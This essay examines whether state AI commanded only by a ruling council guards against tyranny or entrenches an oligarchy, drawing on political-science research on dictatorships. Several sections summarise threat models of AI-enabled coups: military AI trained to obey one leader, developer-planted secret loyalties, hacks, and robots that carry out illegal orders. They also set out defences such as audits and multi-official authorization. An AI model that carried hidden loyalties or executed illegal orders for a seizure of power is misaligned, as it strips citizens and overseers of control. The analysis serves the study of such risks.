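# Does AI that no single faction can control protect citizens or entrench an oligarchy?

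## What it means to put state AI under shared control

Suppose a council of five governs a country whose police are mostly machines: patrol drones, ground robots, and software that watches street cameras. When three of the five vote to clear a square or arrest a suspect, the machines carry out the order. If the interior minister, who is one of the five, sends the same order alone, the machines refuse it and alert the other four.

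This arrangement is an example of shared-control AI, meaning state AI that uses force or surveillance only on the authority of a collective ruling body and refuses orders from any one member or faction. It is a proposal that no state uses to run its army or police today, so any claim about its political effects extrapolates from regimes with human soldiers and police. It is unclear whether citizens should welcome the idea. A police force that no minister can turn on the others seems to guard against dictatorship, but it might also keep the five in power together for as long as they like.

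A majority of the ruling body can itself be a faction. In a five-member body with simple majority rule, three members can order the AI to arrest the other two. If arrested members lose their seats, two of the remaining three can then have the third arrested. The country now has two rulers, even though the AI followed a valid vote each time. A unanimity rule prevents this but gives every member a veto over everything the police do. A workable design would probably need a stricter voting threshold for orders against members than for ordinary policing. It would also need a deadlock rule, which sets what the AI does when the ruling body cannot agree.

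Control of state AI is shared only if the people who formally hold it also have it in practice. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical case where this fails. A nine-seat council directs America's AI, but the council's own systems, all built on one company's architecture, subtly further that company's interests.

A government's ruling coalition is the people whose support it needs to stay in power. It may include a general who has no council seat and exclude council members whose support isn't needed. Below the coalition are the enforcers, the soldiers, police and officials whose obedience repression depends on. Machines could shrink both groups, because a ruler who can replace a general's troops may no longer need the general's support.

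In a closed oligarchy, a small group shares power and alone decides who belongs to it. The five-member council is a closed oligarchy if it fills its own vacancies, but not if voters fill them. Under personal rule, which political scientists call personalist rule, one leader decides policy and appointments without effective checks from colleagues. An elite split is an open conflict within the ruling coalition over leadership, policy or how to treat opponents; private complaints do not count. Elite cohesion is how loyal the coalition's members stay to it under pressure.

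### Svolik's two problems

Aristotle thought oligarchy less safe than democracy because oligarchs may fall out with one another as well as with the people. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik builds a theory of dictatorship on these two dangers. He calls the danger that a ruler and his allies turn on each other the power-sharing problem, and the danger that the population rises against its rulers the control problem.

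Authoritarian leaders forced from office between 1946 and 2008 were removed far more often by regime insiders than by the public. Svolik counted 316 leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means in that period, and could establish how it happened for 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count excludes leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a hereditary succession or a vote by a ruling body.

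A leader can fall, however, without the regime falling. A regime fails when its rules about who may rule come to an end. When Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Soviet Union kept its rules, and the Communist Party went on choosing the country's rulers for another quarter of a century. In Romania in December 1989, the leader and the regime fell together. Riots spread from Timişoara to the capital and then across the country, the army refused to go on using force against the population, and within three days Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest and one-party rule was over. Svolik's 205 removals therefore show how dangerous colleagues are to a leader, but not that quarrels at the top destroy the system, let alone that they bring democratization, the change from a non-democratic regime to one in which voters choose the rulers in free and competitive elections.

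Rulers and their allies often fail to share power peacefully, which Svolik attributes to two conditions of life in a dictatorship. No independent authority can enforce an agreement between the leader and his allies, and either side can always resort to violence to settle a dispute. This creates a commitment problem, because both sides would like to rely on a promise to share power, but nothing stops one of them from breaking it later. The allies' only effective deterrent is the threat to overthrow the leader, which is poorly suited to small violations. If the leader takes slightly more than his share, such as an extra ministry or military command, the allies could rebel, but they cannot be sure of winning and may be killed if they lose. So they let it pass. Each successful grab makes the leader harder to remove, and after several of them a rebellion has no chance of success.

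Svolik calls the stage before that point contested autocracy, in which the allies can still check the leader, imperfectly, by threatening to rebel. After that point the allies can no longer make a credible threat, and the leader has personal rule, which Svolik calls established autocracy. Joseph Stalin started as first among equals and became an established autocrat. Svolik expects few leaders to get that far, but some in every kind of dictatorship.

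Politburos and ruling councils help to prevent this because their regular meetings and formal rules expose a grab for power early, but they cannot punish it. In China, the institutions of collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who each presided over two evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, whose following and charisma far exceeded those of their contemporaries. Svolik concludes that such institutions break down unless a credible threat of force backs them. Shared-control AI would differ from a politburo on this point, because the rule about who may use force would be built into the weapons.

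Rulers use favours and force to contain the threat from below, but using force makes them dependent on the people who supply it. Soldiers strong enough to put down an uprising can also unseat the government, and once a regime cannot survive without them, they ask for privileges and a say in policy. Svolik gives this as the reason why Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who ruled Tunisia until 2011, kept his military small and underequipped. Ceauşescu had the opposite problem, because his army stopped shooting. Automated police might spare a government both problems, since drones do not need to be paid or given a say in policy and, if they work as their builders intend, would fire on a crowd when ordered.

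### The two claims

The argument that shared control protects citizens starts from a would-be tyrant's need for helpers. Until now, anyone seizing a state has needed other people to arrest and shoot opponents, and those people could refuse. AI that obeys one official removes that obstacle. 80,000 Hours lists military systems trained to be loyal to a head of state or another official, instead of to the rule of law, among the routes to an AI-enabled coup. If the systems take orders only from the ruling body as a whole, no single official has the means to stage a coup. Power stays divided among several people, and the state cannot commit its worst abuses until enough of them agree.

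On the opposing view, the same features keep the public out of power. Splits among rulers have often helped bring about democracy, because a faction that is losing inside the regime has reason to seek allies outside it. If no faction can seize the AI, a losing faction has little to offer an outside ally and poses little threat to the winners. The public's own leverage over the government also weakens. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that capable AI and humanoid robots would break the mutual dependence between elites and everyone else, because neither output nor military power would depend on population size. Elites would then have an incentive to reverse reforms such as public education. 80,000 Hours adds that people with no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert cannot achieve much with a strike or an uprising.

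Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be catastrophic. His argument and that of 80,000 Hours are about automation in general. They apply just as well to machines under a single dictator, so they cannot by themselves count against sharing control. They do show how much the case for shared control depends on the alternative. Shared-control AI looks like a gain for citizens compared with automated police that one person commands, but a loss compared with human police, who might refuse to fire. Both judgements could be correct, and which matters more in a given country depends on whether its government will automate its police anyway.

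### What citizens have at stake

Three outcomes matter to people living under such a system: the chance of one-person tyranny, how the regime treats them while it lasts, and the chance of reaching democracy (or of keeping it, where they already have it). One can improve while another worsens. Rulers who share power securely may still be murderous. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and 80,000 Hours cites them as a case of what a small number of people with unchecked power can do. Security might also make rulers milder. Autocrats repress partly to protect their position, so a group certain of keeping power would have less reason to torture dissidents or censor the press, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. 80,000 Hours raises this possibility but doesn't find it very persuasive, and even if it is right, milder treatment would not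 bring free elections any closer.

The answer may also differ with the regime that adopts the AI.

- **A working democracy.** Voters decide, directly or through their representatives, who sits on the body that commands the machines. The obvious danger is a president or minister who uses automated forces to cancel the next election, and shared control is aimed squarely at that danger. It does less against a governing body that agrees, as a body, to stop holding elections.
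- **A contested autocracy.** A leader and his allies hold each other in check by threat, and the contest could still end in personal rule, in a stable bargain or in an elite split. Shared control might block the slide into personal rule. It might also freeze a struggle that would have given outsiders an opening.
- **A closed oligarchy.** The members have already settled how to divide power among themselves. Shared control would protect that settlement from their own ambitions, and would protect all of them from everybody else.

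Established personal rule is not on the list because once an autocrat's allies can no longer threaten him, nobody is strong enough to make him accept shared control.

### How far armies and police had automated by late 2026

Unmanned machines did much of the fighting in Ukraine by the autumn of 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, attributed 95% of battlefield strikes to drones (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October, more than four times January's 7,511 (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The vast majority were simple supply runs, but armed robots have also attacked without infantry. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes one such assault, which Russian drones defeated.

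These figures count machines without a crew, which may still have a pilot a few kilometres away. Both armies use AI to recognize targets, to navigate and to guide drones onto a target, but McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that the battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived". She thinks hundreds or thousands of such drones could plausibly be operating on a battlefield within a few years. American forces were no further along. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and drones that still needed significant involvement from their pilots.

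Police had automated less. Chinese cities have put robots on traffic duty, and AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) cites the maker's figures of nearly 50 machines in about eight cities, with close to 200 expected by the end of the year. The robots work without remote control from seven in the morning to six in the evening, moving between set positions at an intersection and warning cyclists who ride without helmets. They carry no guns and cannot arrest anyone. *Robotic dog plays officer* (Zhao, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, describes police drones shown at a trade fair in September that take off, patrol and stream video on their own, though an exhibit is weak evidence of what police forces use. Watching and warning are also much narrower powers than those of the imaginary council's police.

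International law does not yet settle how much autonomy weapons may have. Talks at the United Nations in November gave governments two years to suggest rules for autonomous weapons, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

The United States is designing a command for its autonomous forces with a conventional chain of command. The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress has to authorize a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if no legislation passes. The two officials who run the project report directly to him,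 and the Pentagon will send its choice of commander to the president. Congress can refuse a law or a budget, but military orders pass down a chain headed by one person, whom shared control would replace with a group.

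## The argument that shared control protects citizens from tyranny

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Rulers have needed many people's cooperation to take power and keep it, and those people could refuse.
2. AI loyal to one person removes that need.
3. AI that acts only on collective authority restores a check, because a would-be tyrant must again win over people who can say no.
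4. Citizens fare worse under one unchecked ruler than under a group whose members constrain each other.
5. Citizens are therefore safer when state AI is under shared control than when it obeys one person.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues for the first three premises. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how societies could handle far more capable AI. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, and the evidence for it comes from political scientists who study dictatorships with human soldiers.

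### Rulers and their helpers

Forethought argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on rulers throughout history. It says established democracies rarely see coups because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an officer who plans a coup cannot count on their support.

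The premise is sound, but it is easy to overstate how many helpers a ruler needs. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Rulers have also recruited helpers who won't refuse. Saddam Hussein created the Special Republican Guard after the 1991 Gulf War, when he faced Shia and Kurdish uprisings and the United States was calling for a coup. He put his younger son in charge and filled it with Sunnis, members of loyal tribes and relatives from his home region of Tikrit. These men expected to lose everything if he fell. According to *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022), Iraq's mainly Sunni forces kept defending him through repeated uprisings in the 1990s, until a foreign invasion ended the regime in 2003.

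But when a ruler favours some units, the others have a reason to desert. In Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011, some of the security forces stayed loyal and others deserted. A ruler can use privileges and family ties to keep some soldiers loyal, but is unlikely to keep all of them.

### What loyal machines would change

A ruler would not need privileges or family ties to make machines obey. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could let one person, or a handful, take over a state. Officials could openly design AI systems to obey a particular leader. Someone who builds the systems could give them a loyalty that stays hidden until that person calls on it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its advantage in strategy, weapons design or hacking.

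The first of these can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers in a hurry because tension with a rival state is rising. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when they conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations.

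Forethought expects that such a ruler could afterwards replace even his closest allies with AI, which would leave him with almost no ruling coalition to satisfy. The Iraqi president, by contrast, needed his guardsmen for as long as he ruled.

This second premise is a forecast. Forethought says that all three dangers depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that open and secret loyalties matter only once governments and armies use AI widely. Even in Ukraine, people still piloted many of the machines in late 2026. A robot army would also need people to build, charge and repair it until other robots could do that work, and those people could refuse too.

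Partial automation might be enough, though. If a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, a similar force of loyal machines might be too, provided their commander could keep everyone else from intervening. The premise could therefore come true well before any army stops using human soldiers.

### Putting a check back

To guard against openly loyal machines, Forethought proposes a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggests two ways to apply the rule. Orders could pass through several officials in the normal military hierarchy, or they could require approval from several high-ranking officials, perhaps with a veto for judges. Shared-control AI is a version of the second approach. The first offers less protection wherever the person at the top can dismiss any official who refuses an order.

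The restored check would rely on a handful of officials, where the old one relied on thousands of soldiers. A would-be tyrant would therefore have fewer people to persuade and would know who they all were.

Who appoints the members of a council that controls AI matters at least as much as how many votes a decision requires, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chair of a five-member council wants to turn the machines on the opposition and needs three votes. If each of the other four members has a one in five chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, the chair gets the two extra votes about 18% of the time. Under a unanimity rule, the chair succeeds less than 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the chair picked the other four, and each has a four in five chance of agreeing, again independently. The plan then succeeds 97% of the time under majority rule and 41% of the time under unanimity.

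The check also fails if the machines don't follow the rule. A hidden loyalty to the developer or a successful hack would make the council's votes irrelevant. Forethought therefore wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and developers to let outside auditors examine their models and training data for secret loyalties. It also wants AI companies to have security that their own senior executives can't bypass.

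Powerful people would have to accept all this, and Forethought argues that doing so is in their own interest. Nobody can be sure today who will be able to seize power with AI, so even a very powerful leader has good reason to want strong protections in case somebody else seizes it first. The argument borrows from philosophy the idea of a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules before they learn what position they will hold.

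Shared control appeals less to a leader who can already guess who would control AI without it. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview that Fortune republished in July, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) describes a clear push by Xi Jinping to centralize control over China's AI sector. One of Xi's closest allies leads the commission that oversees the sector. A leader in that position has less to fear from loyal AI than anyone else in the country, and less reason to give it up.

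Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but gives three reasons to build them anyway. A government cannot rewrite its suppliers' terms of service by itself. Other powerful people would lose out if the safeguards were removed, and could resist. And many leaders may be opportunists, who would take power if they could do so easily but would not spend years working for it.

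What people would agree to also depends on who is behind the veil of ignorance. Five council members who don't know which of them might end up commanding loyal machines could readily agree that none of them should. Someone who didn't know whether they would sit on the council or live under it would also want other protections, starting with a way to vote the council out. Forethought hopes for a consensus that no small group should be able to seize power, and wrote its recommendations for democracies. Its report therefore lends little support to a closed council of five, which is itself a small group.

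### Does personal rule mean more repression?

Research on what happens to citizens when a dictatorship becomes more personal bears on the fourth premise. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) measured personal rule by degrees instead of sorting regimes into types, and found that repression increases as power becomes more personal. Bagwell, Rains and LaVelle (2024), in *Of One's Own Making*, used data from 1991 to 2019 and reached the compatible result that human rights can suffer under leaders who justify their rule by their own personal qualities.

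Chin and colleagues come closest to addressing whom the security forces obey. They scored every dictatorship between 1946 and 2010 on how far the ruler had brought those forces under his personal control, using five signs: whether he created paramilitary units loyal to himself, controlled the security apparatus directly, chose the top officers at will, purged officers for disloyalty, and promoted them for loyalty.

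They then looked at 181 major nonviolent protest episodes under 111 regimes in 81 countries, and compared repression in the year a protest began with repression in the three years before it. Regimes with more personal security forces answered protest with more repression. The difference was large in the first year and close to zero by the fifth year.

Personal security forces were also associated with fewer protests and fewer transitions to democracy. Major nonviolent protests began in 3.8% of the years that Chin and colleagues studied, and a one-standard-deviation rise in their score lowered that chance by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The same rise lowered the yearly chance of a democratic transition by 2.2 to 2.3 points, which is about the size of the average chance. Controlling for dozens of other factors did not change the protest result.

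This looks like strong evidence for keeping state AI out of one person's hands, but Chin and colleagues' explanation limits how far it applies to AI. In their account, personally loyal troops shoot because they have no future under another government. Other troops do have one, so they are more likely to desert when ordered to fire. Part of the difference therefore comes from soldiers who disobeyed. Shared-control AI would not disobey a valid vote, so citizens would lose that protection, just as they would under a dictator's machines. Premise 4 would then depend on the claim that councils give milder orders than dictators.

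Shared control may protect citizens because colleagues who can say no can stop a ruler's worst ideas, including deadly policies as well as violent repression. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper on how autocracies degenerate, models a regime in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other and subordinates who know better cannot stop a disastrous order. Its examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's forced collectivization. A council with a real vote over the use of force would at least have to hear objections, but its veto would cover the police and the army and might not extend to farm policy.

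Other findings are less favourable to this argument. *Personalism and Purges*, a study of 109 autocracies from 1946 to 2008, found that personalist regimes were no more likely than others to purge their elites. More personalist regimes tended to purge less and rely more on buying people off. This may be because a ruler who has already beaten his rivals has fewer left to purge.

Bringing rivals into the government can also change the kind of repression more than the amount. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014), in *A Dictator's Toolkit*, argue that a dictator who does this has less need for broad restrictions on everyone, which breed discontent. But the rivals can use their posts to build a following and overthrow him, so he has more reason to use violence against them. Shared-control AI might reduce that motive for violence, since no rival could take over the AI. That would make people safer,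 mostly those near the top.

### How many people a ruler must please

Premise 4 concerns what a government does for its citizens as well as repression. The standard account is the selectorate theory of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and its members include the ruling coalition. A leader can spend money on private rewards for the coalition or on public goods such as clean water, which benefit everyone. Private rewards become more attractive as the coalition gets smaller.

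A leader with a budget of $100 million could divide it in cash among the members of a coalition or spend it on a water system worth $500 to each person in the country. A coalition of five would prefer the cash, which comes to $20 million each. In a coalition of a million, each member's share would be only $100, so they would prefer the water system. The preference changes at 200,000 members, where each share of the cash is worth $500.

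By this reasoning, moving from one ruler to five makes no difference, because both numbers are far below 200,000. Automation could even reduce citizens' protection by shrinking the coalition that a government has to pay.

The theory also explains why members of such a council would be well paid. Someone who deserts a leader for a challenger risks being left out of the challenger's coalition. If the challenger needs only a few supporters from a large pool, that risk is high, and the leader can keep people loyal with little pay. On a five-member council where three votes decide, a deserter has about three chances in five of ending up on the winning side. Leaving is less risky, so the leader has to pay members well to stay. Shared control would give members more bargaining power over the leader, which they could use to enrich themselves.

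Data on economic growth fit part of this account. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared democracies, personalist autocracies and institutionalized autocracies, where institutions such as a ruling party constrain the leader. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. A country that grows one percentage point faster for fifty years ends up 64% richer than it otherwise would.

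The gap is less certain after controlling for lasting differences between countries and their recent economic history. Blattman and colleagues tried six measures of personal rule and found a statistically significant growth penalty with two of them. By one of these measures, personalist autocracies also had lower school enrolment and higher child mortality than institutionalized ones, as selectorate theory predicts. By the other, the clearest differences were in private investment and productivity.

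The definitions matter even more for shared control. Blattman and colleagues define personalist rule as the concentration of power in one ruler or a small elite, so a closed council of five could count as personalist. Their examples of institutionalized autocracy are Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party and Singapore under the People's Action Party, both run by mass parties. The measure that showed the gaps in schooling and child mortality counts the branches of government that can veto a policy change and accounts for whether their members want the same things, so five like-minded rulers might score little better than one.

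### Whom the check protects

The main objection to the argument is that shared control protects the members of the ruling body from each other but doesn't stop them from agreeing to hurt everyone else. This happened in Argentina, where the commanders of the army, navy and air force took power as a junta in March 1976. The regime killed or disappeared 20,000 to 30,000 people by 1983, according to figures cited in *The Grim Reaper* (Alemán, 2021). The officers had planned the campaign before the coup. If their forces had been machines that required the approval of all three services, the machines would have obeyed every order the three commanders agreed on.

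Argentina fits a pattern among military regimes. Alemán analysed 121 countries from 1946 to 2010 and found that communist dictatorships mainly restricted speech, travel and association, while military ones tortured and killed. In Guatemala, the army's counterinsurgency campaigns left more than 150,000 people dead or disappeared, by one of the estimates he cites. Guatemala is a less clear example of collective rule, though, because individual generals dominated some of its governments.

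The record of one-man rule is at least as grim. Stalin's Great Terror, Mao's Cultural Revolution and the Khmer Rouge's killings all took place under communist parties, but Alemán notes that these regimes were highly personal in practice. One-man rule may well carry the greater risk of extreme catastrophe, even though collective rule has also led to mass killings.

To explain why a group of officers would kill so many people, often long after the threat had passed, Alemán draws on the political scientist Kurt Weyland. Weyland argues that closed, hierarchical bodies such as armies misjudge their surroundings because they value uniformity, fall into groupthink and overreact to threats. Broad parties that allow internal disagreement tend to do better. A council whose members all come from the same barracks or the same family would offer few independent opinions.

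Requiring a recorded vote before the machines can act might restrain a council. State terror works best when everyone can see the violence but the government can still deny responsibility. A recorded vote puts each member's name on the order, which could strongly deter anyone who fears a later trial. The deterrent would be much weaker if the council also controlled the records.

A stronger check from colleagues can make a ruler harsher toward opponents. In his interview, Kaire explains why about half of all autocracies became more abusive after opening their economies to private business and foreign trade. Officers and party officials feared that a new business class or opposition leaders would force their way into the ruling group and dilute their influence. Leaders who depended on these insiders had to reassure them, and one way was to crack down on the opposition. To compensate the party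 elite for accepting reforms, Mexico's presidents began repressing opponents they had long tolerated.

The research behind the interview began with *Compensating Autocratic Elites* (Kaire 2019), a statistical study of autocracies around the world. It found that economic opening was associated with more repression only where the leader had reason to fear a rebellion by elites. Where elites were weak or disorganized, leaders could reform without compensating them with repression. *The road to repression* (Kaire 2025) develops the argument at book length.

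How this would work under shared-control AI is uncertain. The elites in these cases had influence because they could stage a coup, and shared control is meant to make coups impossible. But each council member would still have a vote that the others need. A member who feels threatened by a new trade union could offer that vote in exchange for the arrest of the union's organizers. Colleagues who don't care about the union would have little reason to refuse.

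### When the ruling body answers to voters

The argument is much stronger if citizens choose the ruling body. Members who can lose their seats have a reason to care what happens to the union organizers, and a government that needs millions of votes has a reason to build the water system.

Shared control of AI addresses the main danger democracies have faced. Military coups caused half of the democratic breakdowns between 1950 and 2004, and civilian leaders who seized extra powers caused another 38%, according to a count cited in *Powersharing and Democratic Survival* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2016). Both coups and power grabs by civilian leaders would be harder if no general or president could command AI systems alone.

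Graham and colleagues studied whether sharing power helps democracies survive, using data on 19 institutions in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010. The institutions fall into three groups. Inclusive arrangements guarantee particular groups a place in government, for example through reserved seats or a mutual veto. Dispersive arrangements, such as federalism, give power to regions. Constraining arrangements limit what anyone in office can do, through independent courts, protected rights and a ban on serving military officers in the legislature.

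Only the constraints helped consistently. An average democracy in the sample had a 93.3% chance of surviving the next five years. With constraints one standard deviation stronger, the chance was 96.6%, which cuts the risk of failure by about half. Inclusive arrangements had no significant effect across all democracies, though they protected against leaders who seize extra powers. They also helped in countries that had recently come out of civil war, where dispersive arrangements did serious damage. Graham and colleagues mostly measured formal rules, and countries don't adopt such rules at random, but the benefit of constraints remained after many statistical controls.

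On this evidence, the design of the council matters a great deal. If the five seats belong to five parties or ethnic groups, each with a veto over the machines, the system is inclusive power-sharing, which might stop a president's power grab but has no proven general benefit for democracy outside post-war countries. If judges can block an unlawful order and no serving officer has a vote, the system looks more like the constraints that worked. Even then, courts and rights on paper do not make a country democratic. Singapore, which Graham and colleagues list among the countries with strong constraints, has had the same ruling party throughout.

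Graham and colleagues also warn that pacts which make political elites feel safe often come at ordinary citizens' expense. According to an observer they cite, Nigeria's leaders have an informal rule that nobody touches the money a politician has accumulated in office. The study excludes autocracies partly because arrangements that spread power and promote stability may hinder a transition to democracy. But other research they mention links constraints on power to democratization as well.

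Even in a democracy, taking control of AI away from one person means giving it to someone else. Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, discussed this difficulty in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Audits for secret loyalties make it harder for an AI company to stage a coup, but they also stop a well-meaning company from hiding a switch that would disable its systems if a government used them to seize power. Similarly, government oversight restrains AI companies but gives officials more opportunity to abuse their position.

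If the legislature appoints all five members of a council that commands the police, the president can no longer misuse the machines, but a legislative majority may be able to use them to cancel an election. Splitting the appointments among the president, the legislature and the courts would make that harder, as long as no party controls all three.

Hadshar doesn't think the problem is hopeless. She told Qureshi that a great many people still hold a little power each, and that AI tools might help them act together faster than ever before. The same tools could also help people planning a coup.

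## How a neutral enforcer would steady a ruling coalition

Shared-control AI could also help a council that doesn't answer to voters by holding its members to the deals they make with each other. Autocrats today have nobody who can do that. The argument that shared control entrenches a closed oligarchy starts with theories about why deals among autocrats break down.

### Deals that nobody enforces

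Svolik's commitment problem arises between two generals who took power together because they have only their own troops to enforce their agreement. Two companies in a contract dispute can instead go to a court, which can settle it and send bailiffs to collect.

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, distinguish sharing power from sharing money. They count a deal as power sharing only if the ruler would suffer for breaking it. Saudi Arabia offers its citizens well-paid public jobs if they stay out of politics, but this doesn't count, because the jobs give citizens no way to stop the government from going back on the deal.

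A court can constrain a ruler who cannot get rid of it. From the 1890s to the 1960s, the Democratic Party ran the states of the American South as authoritarian regimes. When the US Supreme Court struck down whites-only primaries in 1944, the consequences of disobeying would have been far too severe for those states. They were still subject to a federal constitution that they could not rewrite alone.

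A national dictator usually has no such court above him. He can replace the judges, close the legislature or ignore his term limit, and if institutions are weak he faces few consequences. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because a ruler who wants to bind himself through institutions needs them to be strong already, and where they are weak his allies have to protect themselves.

### How allies hold a ruler to his word

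In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Svolik and the political scientist Carles Boix built a mathematical model of how this works. It starts with a ruler too weak to govern alone. If staying in office takes 60% of the country's power, a ruler with 20% must recruit allies with another 40%, and he promises them part of the government's income.

A challenger also needs 60%. The notables outside the coalition hold 40%, so even if they all join him, he must win over half of the ruler's allies to get the other 20%. If the ruler's own power grows to 35%, he needs only 25% from allies. The challenger still needs 20% from those allies, so four-fifths of them would have to desert at once.

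Each ally has to guess what the others will do. The ruler punishes rebels who fail, and loyal allies lose everything if the ruler falls. Plots are also secret, so each ally has a slightly different idea of what the challenger is offering. Boix and Svolik show that an ally should rebel only if the offer exceeds a threshold, which is the sum of the ally's current pay and the punishment for failure, multiplied by the fraction of allies that a rebellion needs.

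Suppose a ruler has cheated an ally, who now receives nothing, and the punishment is equivalent to losing 30. If a rebellion needs half the allies, this ally will join for any offer above 15. If it needs four-fifths, the offer must exceed 24. The ruler has become safer just by growing stronger, even though he has given his allies more reason to hate him.

The model then adds the assumption that only the ruler sees the government's accounts. The government's income collapses in some years, so when the allies aren't paid, they cannot tell whether the money ran out or the ruler stole it. To deter theft, they have to threaten rebellion whenever they aren't paid, which means they will sometimes overthrow a ruler who truthfully reported a crisis.

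Regular council meetings and budget reviews let everyone see the accounts. The allies then need to rebel only if the ruler cheats them or bypasses the council, which can let power-sharing survive where it would otherwise collapse. But the council cannot punish the cheating it exposes, so a ruler who is too strong to overthrow can cheat openly.

Until Stalin's purges of 1936–38, the Soviet Politburo generally followed its rules on membership and agenda and decided the main questions of policy. Afterwards its formal rules stayed much the same, but Stalin made the important decisions with four to eight people he picked himself. They often met late at night and kept no records.

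Changes in Stalin's position suggest that his power over his colleagues was the cause. They regained some independence during the Second World War, and he attacked several of them as soon as it ended. From 1950 to 1952, when his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow, they met without him about 40 times a year. They set up committees with fixed members and regular agendas, which became a basis for collective leadership after his death.

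Boix and Svolik also looked for this pattern in data on dictatorships since 1950. They reasoned that a ruler whose country depends on a single product can hire subordinates to run that industry and needs fewer allies. A typical dictatorship with a varied economy had about a 1 in 8 chance of creating a legislature in a given year, compared with 1 in 28 for one that exported a single product. Dependence on oil made no significant difference, though, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If the reasoning is right, a ruler with an automated army that obeys only him should be even less inclined to share power.

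They also found fewer coups in dictatorships that had legislatures. It is less clear whether legislatures reduce coups by making a ruler's promises credible. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival*, a 2025 article in Comparative Political Studies, describes the empirical support for this explanation as limited.

### Why strong allies may do nothing

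Boix and Svolik's rebels have a personal reason to act, because only those who join the challenger get a place in his government. But when a council member defends an existing arrangement by stopping the chair from grabbing more power, all the other members benefit, including those who kept quiet.

Suppose the chair of a five-member council takes over a ministry, leaving each of the other four worse off by 5 points. Any one of them could stop the chair by objecting in public, but the objector would make a dangerous enemy and lose 8 points as a result. An objection would save the four of them 20 points in total, but whoever made it would lose 8 to avoid losing 5. Each therefore waits for somebody else to object, which economists call free riding.

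It may help explain why some ruling coalitions are strong enough to resist a dictator's power grab but fail to do so, a puzzle posed in *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026). It also gives allies another reason to let small grabs pass, besides the risk of a failed rebellion. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter describe power becoming concentrated in one person through small steps like these, which wear down collective decision-making in many types of regime.

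If the council's chair ordered a police force of AIs under shared control to occupy the ministry, the AIs would refuse, so no colleague would have to risk being the first to object. But they would not stop a chair who took over the ministry by decree, unless the council had instructed them to treat such a decree as invalid.

### Promotions and guns

Rulers have found other ways to make allies feel safe. In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008), the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni begins with a rival who has to choose between a career in the regime and a power base of his own, such as friends in the army. If he chooses the career, the dictator has no reason to reward him, because he is harmless. If he builds a strong enough power base, money won't keep him loyal, because he can take it and rebel anyway. Ambitious people therefore have a reason to build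 a power base that threatens the dictator, since they would get nothing for being loyal.

Magaloni's solution is a ruling party that decides who gets which job. An official who receives nothing this year may stay loyal if he expects a seat in the legislature later and perhaps a governorship after that. For this to work, the party must be likely to last, and the dictator must give up his absolute control over appointments. He can still purge people, but if he does it too often, nobody will believe the promise of later jobs.

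Mexico's long-ruling party kept its coalition stable for almost 70 years. Its founder, Plutarco Elías Calles, won over the other revolutionary warlords in 1929 by ruling out his own re-election. About a quarter of the army rebelled against the new party and lost, in what Boix and Svolik call the last insurrection in Mexican politics. The party then replaced the president every six years, so ambitious rivals could wait their turn. By contrast, Mexico had gone through more than 50 presidents in its first four decades after independence.

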